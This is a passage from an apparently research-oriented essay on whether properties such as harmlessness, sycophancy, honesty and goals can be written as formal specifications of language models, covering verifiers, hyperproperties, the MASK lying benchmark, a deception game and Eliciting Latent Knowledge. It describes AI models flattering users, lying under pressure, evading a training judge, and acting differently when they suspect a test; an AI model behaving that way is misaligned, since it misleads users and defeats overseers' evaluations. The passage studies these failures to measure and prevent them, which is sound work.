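| Nazeri and colleagues | one | the harmful ones that the search finds, up to 128 tokens in the tests | the probability of harm, from below |
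| Emde and colleagues | every prompt | each forbidden reply separately | the probability of that reply, from above |

What people would want for a property such as harmlessness is

for all x in R: P(x) ≥ τ,

where R is a large region of prompts and P(x) covers replies of realistic length. The statement is easy to write once someone has chosen R and the oracle, and it is decidable in principle if prompts and replies have a maximum length. No method yet makes a useful version of this check affordable for large regions and long replies.

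For small regions and short replies, checking one prompt at a time may already be practical. BEAVER averaged 4.7 seconds per prompt on the code task when it handled 32 prompts at once. At that rate, checking the 27 questions about opening locks, doors and safes would take about two minutes. Checking the 596,001 versions of a 20-word sentence with up to three words replaced by synonyms would take about a month, although the verifier might fail to reach a verdict on many of them. If all 20 words could be replaced, the check would take over a trillion years, even with replies of only 32 tokens.

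## Can sycophancy and inconsistency be written as relations between answers?

Suppose a user asks a model whether a bridge design is safe, and the model says yes. Another user asks the same question but adds "I don't think it is", and the model says no. Either answer could be correct, and neither looks sycophantic by itself. The sycophancy shows only when someone compares the two answers, so a specification that rules it out has to relate one run of the model to another.

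### Why one run is not enough

Let x be a prompt that asks a yes-or-no question neutrally, and let x′ be the same prompt with an added sentence saying the user thinks the answer is no. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can answer the pair in four ways.

| Answer to x | Answer to x′ | Effect of the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | none |
| no | no | none |
| yes | no | the answer changes |
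| no | yes | the answer changes |

An ordinary input-output specification sets acceptable answers for each prompt separately. To accept the models in the first two rows, it must allow both answers to both prompts, so it also accepts the models in the last two rows. For the same reason, a set of forbidden prompt-answer pairs failed to rule out three explanations that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

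A condition on several runs taken together is a hyperproperty, or relational specification. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, write it for v runs of a network f as

for all (x₁, …, xᵥ) in X: (x₁, …, xᵥ, f(x₁), …, f(xᵥ)) is in Y.

X contains the groups of inputs to compare, and Y contains the acceptable combinations of inputs and outputs. For sycophancy, each group in X is a pair of matched prompts (v = 2), one with the user's view and one without, and Y requires f(x) = f(x′).

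Local robustness can be checked without comparing two answers because, as Boetius and Leue explain, it has a fixed reference point. Someone has already labelled the original picture, so one run shows whether the model mislabels a nearby picture. Questions with known answers work the same way, so "The model names Paris as the capital of France, whatever the user believes" is an ordinary specification. But most requests for advice or opinion have no known correct answer, and even where there is one, a model that gets it wrong whatever the user believes is ignorant rather than sycophantic.

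### Two copies of one network

Verifiers can handle hyperproperties through self-composition, which turns two runs of one network into a single run of a larger one. In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry (2022) place two copies of a network side by side, with no connections between them, and feed x to one and x′ to the other. A final layer computes |f(x) − f(x′)|, which ReLUs can do because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). The resulting product network takes the pair (x, x′) as input, so "the two answers are equal" becomes the ordinary postcondition "the output is 0". Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB allows two copies of a network in one query, so it can express the same comparison directly.

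For the small network from the first section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, the specification is that y changes by at most 0.2 if neither input changes by more than 0.1. The verifier has to bound the difference between the outputs of two copies of the network. Interval arithmetic put y between −1 and 2, so if the verifier treats the copies separately, it can conclude only that their outputs differ by at most 3.

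It does better by tracking the differences between the copies. Let a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, and write Δ for a value in the second copy minus the corresponding value in the first.

- Δx₁ and Δx₂ lie in [−0.1, 0.1], so Δa and Δb lie in [−0.2, 0.2].
- A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so the differences after the ReLUs also lie in [−0.2, 0.2].
- Δy is one of these minus the other, so it lies in [−0.4, 0.4].

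Splitting on the signs of Δa and Δb proves the specification. If the signs agree, the two ReLU outputs change in the same direction, so their difference changes by at most 0.2. If Δa ≥ 0 and Δb ≤ 0, then Δy is at least 0 and at most Δa − Δb = 2Δx₂, which is at most 0.2. The remaining case is symmetric. The bound can't be tighter, because moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6) raises y from 1 to 1.2.

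### Global robustness

Local robustness covers inputs near one labelled example. The obvious way to extend it to every input is

for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)),

where class(f(x)) is the label with the highest probability. Almost no useful classifier satisfies this. Suppose a network labels one picture "cat" and another "dog". Someone can turn the first picture into the second through a series of changes no larger than ε, and at some step the label has to switch. The pictures on either side of that step violate the specification. If the input region is connected, only a network that gives every input the same label can pass.

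One repair drops the labels and limits how far an output score may move, as in the small example:

for all x, x′ in the region: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, keep the labels but ignore uncertain decisions. Let conf(f(x)) be the probability of the network's top label. Their version is

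for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > κ ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

With κ = 0.75, a network may switch from "cat" to "dog" between two similar pictures if it gives neither label more than 75% confidence. If it gives "cat" 95% confidence for one picture, it must also label every picture within ε of that one "cat". Global fairness has the same form, except that x and x′ describe people who differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and are otherwise the same or nearly the same.

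### What verifiers have proved

The early results concern very small networks. Khedr and Shoukry used networks with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons to predict, for example, whether someone earns more than $50,000 from tables of personal data. They divided the possible inputs into groups with the same categorical features and counted the groups in which the verifier proved there was no violation. In one test, a check around the training examples certified 100%, while the global check certified 65.98%. For another income network, training with a penalty for unfairness raised the certified share from 6.40% to 100% but lowered accuracy from 84.55% to 82.34%.

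The 100% figure is based on a definition that also counts people with slightly different ages or working hours as similar. If age and hours can vary continuously, the argument about cats and dogs applies within each group, so the certified network must give everyone in the group the same answer, whatever their age or hours.

Athavale and colleagues verified networks with up to 50 neurons. In a network that assesses credit risk, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. In a network that predicts reoffending, proving that ethnicity makes no difference to the prediction required a threshold of 0.999 and took almost three hours. A real counterexample had a confidence of 0.969.

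The method approximates the confidence, with an error of up to about (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² for n labels. This maximum is 0 for two labels and 0.17 for three. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it would be 0.99, which would make the approximation useless.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the splitting on differences used in the small proof. Its tool, SABRE, first tries an older method that tracks differences without splitting, and splits only when that fails. The table includes problems solved at either stage, with time limits between seven minutes and two hours.

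| Task | Neurons | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 305 | 230 | 109 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected network | 1,034 | 156 | 85 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 9,518 | 156 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 33 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 42 |

The tool solved 319 of the 817 problems (39%), including 115 solved by the older method. SABRE's splitting on differences isn't always better than splitting on single neurons. On CIFAR-10, it solved 23 further problems, compared with 31 for single neurons. Only the ACAS Xu checks cover the network's full operating range. The image checks compare pairs of pictures inside a small box around one picture, so they are "global" only in the form of the specification.

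### Matched prompts for language models

For a language model, x and x′ are texts, and someone has to write the pairs. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) measures sycophancy on such pairs as

P(nudged answer | prompt with the nudge) − P(nudged answer | neutral prompt).

If a model picks answer B 20% of the time when asked neutrally and 55% of the time when the user favours B, the difference is 35 percentage points.

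Many measurements look at single replies instead. *SyPS* (2026) labels a reply as sycophantic if it uncritically endorses the user's belief or framing. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gives 13 models 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement, scoring 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement. It compares each model's usual behaviour with its behaviour when playing any of 275 characters. This relates two runs, but it varies the character rather than the user's view. Counting agreement also penalises a model that would have given the same opinion to anyone. An older test, which *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* also uses, allows for this by treating 50% agreement across its 999 questions as no sycophancy.

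*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares the stances of two replies to the same online post. It first asks a model for a neutral judgement of the post, then sends the post again as if the user had written it. Another language model labels each reply's stance, such as agreement or disagreement, and ignores differences in politeness and empathy. Requiring identical replies would be too strict, because a considerate person might phrase a criticism differently for the author than for a stranger. But the relation is only as reliable as the labels. If there are two possible stances and the judge mislabels 5% of replies at random, a model that never changes its stance would still appear to change it in 9.5% of pairs.

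Random sampling causes a similar problem. A model that answers yes 60% of the time to both prompts will give different answers in 48% of pairs by chance. The specification should therefore compare probabilities rather than single replies. BEAVER's bounds for the two prompts can be combined to bound the change in probability. If the nudged answer has a probability between 0.20 and 0.30 without the nudge and between 0.50 and 0.60 with it, the increase is between 0.20 and 0.40.

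Multiple-choice questions are much easier. If the answer is a single token, one run gives its exact probability. For 1,000 questions, with two possible views in 20 wordings each, a program needs 1,000 neutral runs and 40,000 nudged ones to determine whether the specification holds for every pair. This is practical, but it covers only those questions and wordings. Users can apply pressure in subtler ways, such as with tag questions. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examines the effect of such questions on 106 models.

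### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model towards the relation. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use a model's own replies to clean prompts as training data, teaching it to behave the same way when the prompt also contains an irrelevant cue, such as a leading question. One version of the method matches the model's outputs and the other matches its internal activations. They report that both versions reduce sycophancy equally well, but that matching outputs works better against jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to defeat the model's refusals. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* extends the comparison to four methods on five models.

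The method doesn't need a set of correct answers, which is why Irpan and colleagues argue that some alignment problems are better treated as problems of consistency than of finding the best response. But if the model answers the clean prompt incorrectly, training teaches it to repeat the mistake under pressure.

### Certificates for counterfactual bias

The same form can express counterfactual bias, which occurs when a model treats two prompts differently even though they are identical except for the group they mention. For example, a program could draw a job, a set of qualifications and two names at random, ask the model to assess both candidates, and have an oracle check whether the assessments differ in substance.

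Lumos's statistical method for single prompts also works for pairs of prompts if each pair counts as one observation, and its certificates have the same limits. The pairs must be independent of each other, but the two prompts within a pair need not be.

Such a certificate can also miss indirect discrimination. Khedr and Shoukry note that removing sensitive attributes from the data isn't enough, because other features can predict them. A model might ignore names and still mark down a candidate for attending a school that mostly serves one group. Different answers are also sometimes appropriate, since a patient's age or sex can change the right medical advice. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to choose which pairs deserve equal treatment.

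### A model that never changes its answer

A model that answers yes to everything satisfies every specification of the form f(x) = f(x′), as does one that always declines to give an opinion. Khedr and Shoukry check for this by reporting how often a network gives the positive answer. When they trained a network for fairness on law-school data, the certified share rose from 6.87% to 51.87%, but positive answers fell from 21.51% to 9.10% and accuracy from 87.60% to 79.92%. Some of the gain in fairness may therefore have come from giving more people a negative answer.

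A model can be invariant to the user's view and still flatter. If it calls every poem brilliant, including poems whose authors say they are bad, its answer never changes with the author's opinion. If it also gives strangers the same praise for those poems, comparing its replies to authors and strangers won't reveal the flattery either.

Other relations can exclude some of these models. A question and its negation should get opposite answers, so a model that says yes to both "Is 91 a prime number?" and "Is 91 a composite number?" is inconsistent. Boetius and Leue also express monotonicity, which requires that an output never move the wrong way when an input increases. Under an analogous rule for essays, adding factual errors would never raise the mark. The model that calls everything brilliant still passes unless the rule requires the mark to fall. Even then, a model can satisfy all of these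 relations and be consistently wrong, for example by calling 91 prime and denying that it is composite. Showing that the answers are true requires an answer key or some other standard.

### When the user's view is evidence

Sometimes a model ought to change its answer. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.80 that the answer to a question is yes, and the user says no. Assume that the user is right with probability r, whatever the true answer, and that this view is independent of what the model already knows. By Bayes' rule, the model's probability of yes should become

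0.8(1 − r) / (0.8(1 − r) + 0.2r).

| How often the user is right (r) | Probability of yes after the user says no |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.63 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.31 |

Suppose a model answers yes and the user disagrees. If the user guesses at random, the model has no reason to change its confidence. If the user is right 70% of the time, the model should become less confident but still answer yes. If the user is right 90% of the time, the model should change its answer.

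Refusing to change its answers can therefore make a model less accurate. Suppose a model answers yes to 100 questions, each with a well-founded probability of 0.80. A user who is right 90% of the time will, on average, disagree on 26 of them and be right on 18 of those 26. Switching whenever they disagree therefore raises the model's average score from 80 to 90. If the user is right only 70% of the time, always switching lowers it from 80 to 70.

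*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures "regressive" sycophancy, in which pressure turns a correct answer into an incorrect one, separately from "progressive" sycophancy, in which pressure turns an incorrect answer into a correct one. But the right regressive rate isn't zero. In the example, the model that correctly defers to the user who is right 90% of the time still makes eight regressive changes, along with 18 progressive ones. And a model that gives in to every user gets credit for a progressive change whenever the user happens to be right.

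*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels each user's claim for its validity, its stakes and how open the question is, so the judge can tell appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting. This is closer to what people mean by sycophancy, but it requires knowledge about each question that the simple relation did not need.

### How far may an answer move?

A specification could allow some movement by requiring

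|P(yes | x′) − P(yes | x)| ≤ δ.

No single δ fits the example. The 70% user should move the probability by 0.17 and the 90% user by 0.49. A limit of 0.17 forbids the second update, while a limit of 0.5 allows someone who is guessing to reverse the answer. Boetius and Leue describe a version in which the allowed change grows with the distance between the inputs, but distance between texts is a poor measure of how much evidence they contain. For example, "I'm an engineer and I tested this bridge" is about as long as "I'm a visitor and I like this bridge" but gives much more evidence.

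The limit could instead follow Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds form. A probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of yes. When the user says no, the model should multiply these odds by (1 − r)/r. For the 70% user, this gives 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1. The specification could require the model's new odds to be within a factor of 1.5 of this value. This allows probabilities from 0.53 to 0.72, so a model that ignores the user and stays at 0.80 now fails.

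This specification has a clear mathematical form, but someone has to supply r. Reliability depends on the user and the subject, and an expert and a bluffer can send the same text. At best, r can be an average over the people who send that prompt, estimated from data about them. The rule also assumes that each statement of a view is new evidence. If a user who is right 70% of the time says no twice, and the model counts both statements, its probability for yes falls to 0.42 and its answer flips, although the repetition added no evidence. In that case, the original requirement that the answer stay the same is right. Finally, the rule treats the probability that the model writes "yes" as its confidence that yes is true, which is reasonable only if answers it gives with 80% probability are right about 80% of the time.

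The confidence-based form of global robustness requires less information, because it needs only an upper limit on users' reliability rather than an estimate for each user. Under Bayes' rule, a user's disagreement should reverse an answer only if the user's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in it. If no user is right more than 90% of the time, a specification can therefore require that any answer the model gives to the neutral prompt with confidence above 0.9 stays the same when a user disagrees. But this doesn't constrain answers below the threshold, and Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can satisfy their version vacuously. Training a sycophantic model to meet the specification might therefore lower its confidence without making it less sycophantic.

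## Can honesty be stated over inputs and outputs alone?

A model is truthful if its statements match the world and honest if they match its beliefs, so it can be consistently wrong without being dishonest. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia is honest if it says so. If it answers "Canberra" to mislead the user, it is dishonest even though the answer is correct.

Truthfulness can be written as an input-output specification whenever someone knows the answers. The precondition picks out the question, and the postcondition compares the reply with an answer key. A specification of honesty would have to compare the reply with the model's belief, which is in neither the prompt nor the reply.

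People often confuse accuracy with honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain that developers report truthfulness tests as evidence of honesty, which makes a model that knows more facts seem morally better. They define a model as inaccurate if its belief B is false, and as lying if it makes a statement S ≠ B with the intent that someone believe S. The table applies these definitions to the question about Australia, assuming that the model intends the user to believe its answer.

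| Belief B | Statement S | Accurate belief? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | yes | no |
| Canberra | Sydney | yes | yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | no | no |
| Sydney | Canberra | no | yes |

Someone who sees only the answer "Canberra" can't tell whether it is a lie. Asking more questions might help, but perhaps not always.

### The identical-answers argument

Suppose two models each read a bridge's inspection report and say whether the bridge is safe. Both reply "Yes" if the report lists at most two cracks, and "Yes, and the inspectors were thorough" if it lists more.

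The sincere model believes that every bridge is safe, and it takes a long list of cracks as a sign of careful inspectors. The lying model works out that a bridge with more than two cracks is dangerous and mentions the inspectors to reassure the user. Given the same report, the two models always give the same reply, but when the report lists three cracks, only the lying model says something it doesn't believe.

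If such a pair is possible, no input-output specification can express honesty:

1. Whether a model meets an input-output specification depends only on which outputs it gives to which inputs.
2. The two models give the same outputs to the same inputs, so every such specification holds for both or for neither.
3. One model is honest and the other is not.
4. Therefore no such specification holds for exactly the honest models.

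Relational specifications can't distinguish the lying model from the sincere one either, because comparing any number of the lying model's replies gives the same result as comparing the sincere model's. Nor can probabilistic specifications if the models sample their replies with the same probabilities, because every bound that holds for one then holds for the other. A faster verifier wouldn't help, since the specification can't express the difference between the models.

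The argument is valid, so the dispute is about whether the pair is possible. The first section described two small networks that compute the same function, one with ReLUs and one without, and anyone can see that difference by inspecting them. A difference in beliefs is harder to find. A sceptic could point out that each bridge model needs an internal value that is 1 when there are more than two cracks and that triggers the remark about inspectors. The "two models" might even be one network, with that value labelled "danger" in one description and "careful inspectors" in the other. Anyone who thinks the models differ has to explain what makes a number inside a network represent danger.

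### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

On a behavioural account, to believe something is to act in certain ways across many situations. People who think a bridge is dangerous drive another way, warn their children and refuse to insure it. A language model may be asked to plan a route for a lorry or price an insurance policy. If the lying model believes the bridge is dangerous, some of its answers should differ from the sincere model's. If no answer to any prompt would differ, a behavioural account gives no reason to say that the models have different beliefs. The pair is then impossible, and the argument fails at step 3.

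Honesty becomes a relation between answers, a hyperproperty like those in the previous section. Let n be a prompt that asks about a fact neutrally, and let p be a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie about it. The specification is

for all (n, p) in X: claim(f(n)) = claim(f(p)),

where claim(f(n)) is the position that the reply takes on the fact. The neutral answer supplies B and the other answer supplies S. Someone still has to choose the pairs in X and build an oracle that extracts the claims, but the specification refers only to prompts and replies.

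### Deception in a game

Honesty also rules out creating false impressions by other means, which this relation doesn't cover. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites research in which language models strategically phrased literally accurate statements to change how people would interpret legislation. It also reports that 7 of 18 papers (39%) on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

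Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues do give one, in *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023). They use structural causal games, which represent a situation as a graph of chance events, decisions and scores (utilities), with arrows showing what influences what. Each agent chooses a policy, a rule for making its decisions, to maximise its expected score. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definitions as follows:

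- **Belief.** An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it is false.
- **Intention.** An agent intends to cause an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to use the other policy.
- **Deception.** An agent deceives a target about a proposition if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the proposition, and the agent does not believe it.

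Their example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it knows which. It either defends or retreats. The target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The target scores 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or leaves a strong one alone. The signaller scores 2 if the target doesn't attack. It also scores 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

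The honest policy is to defend only when strong. The table compares the signaller's expected score under this policy with its score if it always defends.

| Signaller's policy | Target attacks only after a retreat | Target never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 |
| Defend only when strong | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0 |

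If a retreat provokes an attack, the signaller does best by always defending. The target then learns nothing from seeing the signaller defend, and since 90% of signallers are strong, the target does best by not attacking.

When the signaller is weak, this meets the definition of deception:

- The target falsely believes that the signaller is strong. It holds back, as it would if it had observed strength, and it would have attacked if it had observed weakness.
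- The signaller intends to prevent the attack. If the target never attacked, honesty would score 3.0 and always defending only 2.9, so the signaller would switch to the honest policy.
- The signaller does not believe that it is strong, because it would not act differently on observing that it is weak.

This definition doesn't mention mental states or require a false statement. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks the definition in every possible setting of a game, which makes the check sound and complete. The war game has only two settings, strong and weak. An agent trained without safeguards learned the deceptive policy. When the program blocked deceptive policies during training, the agent learned the best honest policy. The researchers acknowledge that checking every setting might be intractable for larger problems.

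Under the third condition, the weak signaller doesn't believe that it is weak either, which is odd because it has just observed that it is. It defends in both cases, so its behaviour doesn't reveal a belief about its strength, and under the definition it therefore has none.

The definition of intention is harder to express in an input-output specification. Suppose another signaller scores 1 for defending and nothing for anything else. It also always defends, so the two policies are identical. But it would still defend if the target never attacked, so it isn't trying to prevent an attack and doesn't deceive anyone. The definitions are behavioural, yet they distinguish two agents that make the same choice in every setting of the game. The difference would appear only if the game changed and the agents could adapt.

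A language model might show this difference in its replies, since a prompt can describe the changed game: "The other side will never attack. Do you defend or retreat?" An input-output specification can include that prompt, but it would capture the signaller's intention only if the model's reply matched what the model would do in that situation.

### How MASK measures lying

Ren and colleagues also treat belief as a pattern of answers. They acknowledge that people dispute whether language models have beliefs. In their test, a model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided it answers related questions consistently.

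Their benchmark contains 1,500 examples. They have published 1,000, and Scale AI, whose researchers helped build it, describes the other 500 as a private set. Each example has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A person wrote a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal. The test then works as follows:

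1. Send the pressure prompt and record the reply.
2. Ask about the proposition neutrally three times. If it is a yes-or-no proposition, also ask two indirect questions.
3. Have another language model judge which answer each reply commits to, if any.
4. If the neutral replies agree, take their answer as B. Count a lie if the reply to the pressure prompt commits to a different answer.

If the neutral replies are inconsistent or show no knowledge, the model has no belief about the proposition and can't lie about it. Repeating the questions makes it less likely that a guess is mistaken for a belief. A model that picks yes or no at random gives the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time. If two more random answers also have to agree, the figure falls to about 6%.

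The test compares S with B but doesn't check for intent. Instead, Ren and colleagues chose prompts whose replies could plausibly mislead a real audience and left out obvious fiction. They also avoided prompts that claim to offer new evidence, since these might change the model's belief. They count only explicit falsehoods, so a model can mislead people by omission and still get a perfect score.

*The MASK Benchmark* tested 30 models that were in wide use in early 2025. Of the ten with listed lying rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, at 26.6%, and Grok 2 the highest, at 63.0%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). In the post announcing the paper, the researchers add that other ways of scoring honesty gave weaker correlations. They are confident only that honesty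 doesn't improve with scale.

Two checks suggest that the labels are reasonable but not precise. People labelled 150 examples by hand, and their final verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. The researchers also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether it had lied. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases compared. This second check relies on the model being honest about its own lies, so it is weak evidence for anyone who doubts that answers reveal beliefs.

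The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so a model that never commits to an answer would score 100%. One reader of the announcement objected that this gives credit for evasion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples, so Claude either evaded the question or had no consistent belief in at least 27% of them.

A consistent liar would also score 100%. If a model says under pressure that the poverty rate was below 5% and repeats this whenever someone asks neutrally, B and S match. The benchmark then labels the model honest but inaccurate. The lying bridge model would get the same label if it told every questioner that the bridge was safe.

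### Scores for recent models

Developers now report much lower rates of lying. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, gives a dishonesty rate of 1.90% for Grok 4.6 and 0.67% for its predecessor, Grok 4.5. A year earlier, the company, then called xAI, released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that this exceeded the 50% limit in the risk framework the company had published a week before. xAI wrote in the model's card that the result was not currently a serious concern because the model was meant for coding. According to the post, the company didn't directly acknowledge breaking the framework.

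These figures don't measure the same thing. SpaceXAI uses a version called MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. This is a sensible correction, because an actor who says "I am the king of Denmark" isn't lying, and many pressure prompts give the model a role. But a judge now has to decide whether the model meant what it said, and a false statement could do damage when the role is that of a spokesperson. The model card doesn't give Grok 4.6's score under the original rules, so readers can't tell from it how much of the fall comes from the new grading.

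Training may explain some of the fall too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says a language model judged how severe any undesirable behaviour was during training, and the company reduced the reward accordingly. Deception was among the tendencies that concerned xAI. Such a penalty could teach a model to say what it believes, but a model could also avoid the penalty by being evasive or by lying in ways the judge misses. If a test misses the same behaviour as the judge, a low score on it wouldn't show which of these the model had learned.

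### Belief as an internal state

On a representational account, a belief is a state inside the system that stands for some part of the world, and behaviour is only evidence of that state. This view gets much of its appeal from the problem of Eliciting Latent Knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in a 2021 report of the same name.

In the main example from "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", an AI system protects a diamond in a vault, and a network predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Another network, the reporter, takes the predictor's internal values as input and outputs answers to questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer. They want its answers to match the predictor's information about the vault, but the answers might instead match what a person watching the cameras would believe.

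| What happens | What the cameras show | Reporter that says what the predictor knows | Reporter that says what a person would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | a diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it openly | an empty stand | no | no |
| A thief takes it and puts a picture in front of the camera | a diamond | no | yes |

Only the first two rows can be in the training data, because people would confidently mislabel the third. The two reporters agree on everything in the data, so training doesn't directly favor the honest one. A benchmark like MASK wouldn't expose the other reporter either. That reporter says "yes" both under pressure and when asked neutrally, so it looks honest but mistaken.

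However, the two reporters give different answers in the third row, so an input-output specification can express the difference between them: "answer no whenever the diamond is gone." But people may be unable to write out the correct answers, because nobody knows which inputs belong in that row. The problem also shows that "what does the predictor know?" seems to have an answer even when no reply has revealed it.

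A representational account also needs criteria for which internal states are beliefs. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). The state should be generally accurate. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't represent both a claim and its negation as true. It should work uniformly across subjects. And the model should use it, so that changing the state changes what the model does. Ren and colleagues cite some evidence of such states. For example, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello keeps an internal record of the board, and the Llama 2 models have structured representations of places and times.

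The criterion of use helps answer the sceptic about the bridge models. Suppose each model has an internal estimate of the bridge's strength. The sincere model outputs "Yes" because its estimate is high. The lying model outputs "Yes" whatever its estimate, and adds the remark about inspectors when the estimate is low. A researcher can edit these estimates directly.

| | Sincere model | Lying model |
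|---|---|---|
| Estimate when the report lists three cracks | high | low |
| Reply | "Yes, and the inspectors were thorough." | "Yes, and the inspectors were thorough." |
| Reply after a researcher reverses the estimate | "No, but the inspectors were thorough." | "Yes." |

Both models use their estimates but give the same reply to every report, so no prompt can reveal the difference between them, though an edit to the network can. A defender of the behavioural account could count the response to such an edit as behaviour. The account could then distinguish the two models, but an input-output specification still could not, because it covers only changes to the prompt. A later section discusses specifications based on beliefs read from a model's internal values.

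Such a pair is easy to describe for one narrow task. For a general language model, the two would have to agree on every prompt, including those about lorries, insurance and repairs. The lying model's low estimate could never lead to an output that the sincere model would not also give. A representational account allows this in principle, but a lying model whose outputs never revealed the lie would be very unusual.

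### What each view has to accept

Someone who accepts the behavioural account can express honesty as a relation between answers, but has to accept that a perfectly consistent liar is honest. If a company can't stop its model from lying about a product under pressure, it could train the model to give the same false answer to neutral questions. The lies would then count as honest mistakes, and the honesty score would rise as accuracy fell. A behaviourist can reasonably reply that the belief has changed only if everything else the model does with the fact has changed too. But this reply makes the specification much larger, because X then has to include every kind of situation in which the belief might show, and someone has to judge which of those situations give the model a reason to deceive.

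Under the representational account, honesty can't be proved from inputs and outputs, however many prompts the proof covers. Two models could treat every user identically while only one of them lies. This difference wouldn't affect users of the current models, but it could matter if the models were retrained, since different internal states may respond differently to the same training. The account also depends on a correct theory of which states are beliefs. If the theory is wrong about which state is the belief, the verdict on honesty is wrong. If the theory implies that models have no beliefs, then no model can lie, as Ren and colleagues point out, and every model passes as honest.

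On either view, a specification that covers only the questions a model might lie about can fail to express honesty. Suppose the input region contains questions about whether bridges are safe but no requests to plan a lorry's route. Two models can give the same answers throughout the region, including that a particular bridge is safe, but outside the region, one sends lorries over the bridge and the other sends them round it. Even a behaviourist can then say that the second model was lying when it called the bridge safe.

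Tests have the same weakness if a model can tell that it is being tested. A model that states its beliefs only when it suspects a test would match an honest model on every test it recognises. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two Claude models that Anthropic released in November 2026 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, though it doesn't show that they lie outside tests.

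## Can a goal be captured by conditions on inputs and outputs?

A goal is a disposition, a fact about what something would do under conditions that may never arise. Fragility is another example, since a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. If we say a chess program has the goal of winning, we are predicting its moves in positions nobody has set up yet, and we expect it to change its plan when the opponent blocks the first one. A program that only replayed a memorised list of winning moves would fail once the opponent did something new.

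### Two goals in one corridor

In a toy example, an agent stands on one square in a row of five, numbered from left to right, and a coin lies on another. At each step the agent moves left or right, and a move into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. The testers always put the coin on square 5 and start the agent on each of the other squares in turn. They test two agents, one that moves towards the coin and one that always moves right.

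| Agent on | Coin on | Moves towards the coin | Always moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | right | right |
| 2 | 5 | right | right |
| 3 | 5 | right | right |
| 4 | 5 | right | right |
| 3 | 1 (not tested) | left | right |

A verifier could prove that both agents move right in every tested layout without establishing which of them goes for the coin. Of the 20 possible layouts, the agents act the same in the ten where the coin is to the agent's right, so the testers could have added six more of these without noticing any difference.

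Other goals fit the same behavior. In all 20 layouts, an agent that heads for square 5 makes the same moves as the one that always goes right. Telling them apart requires a longer corridor.

### The CoinRun experiment

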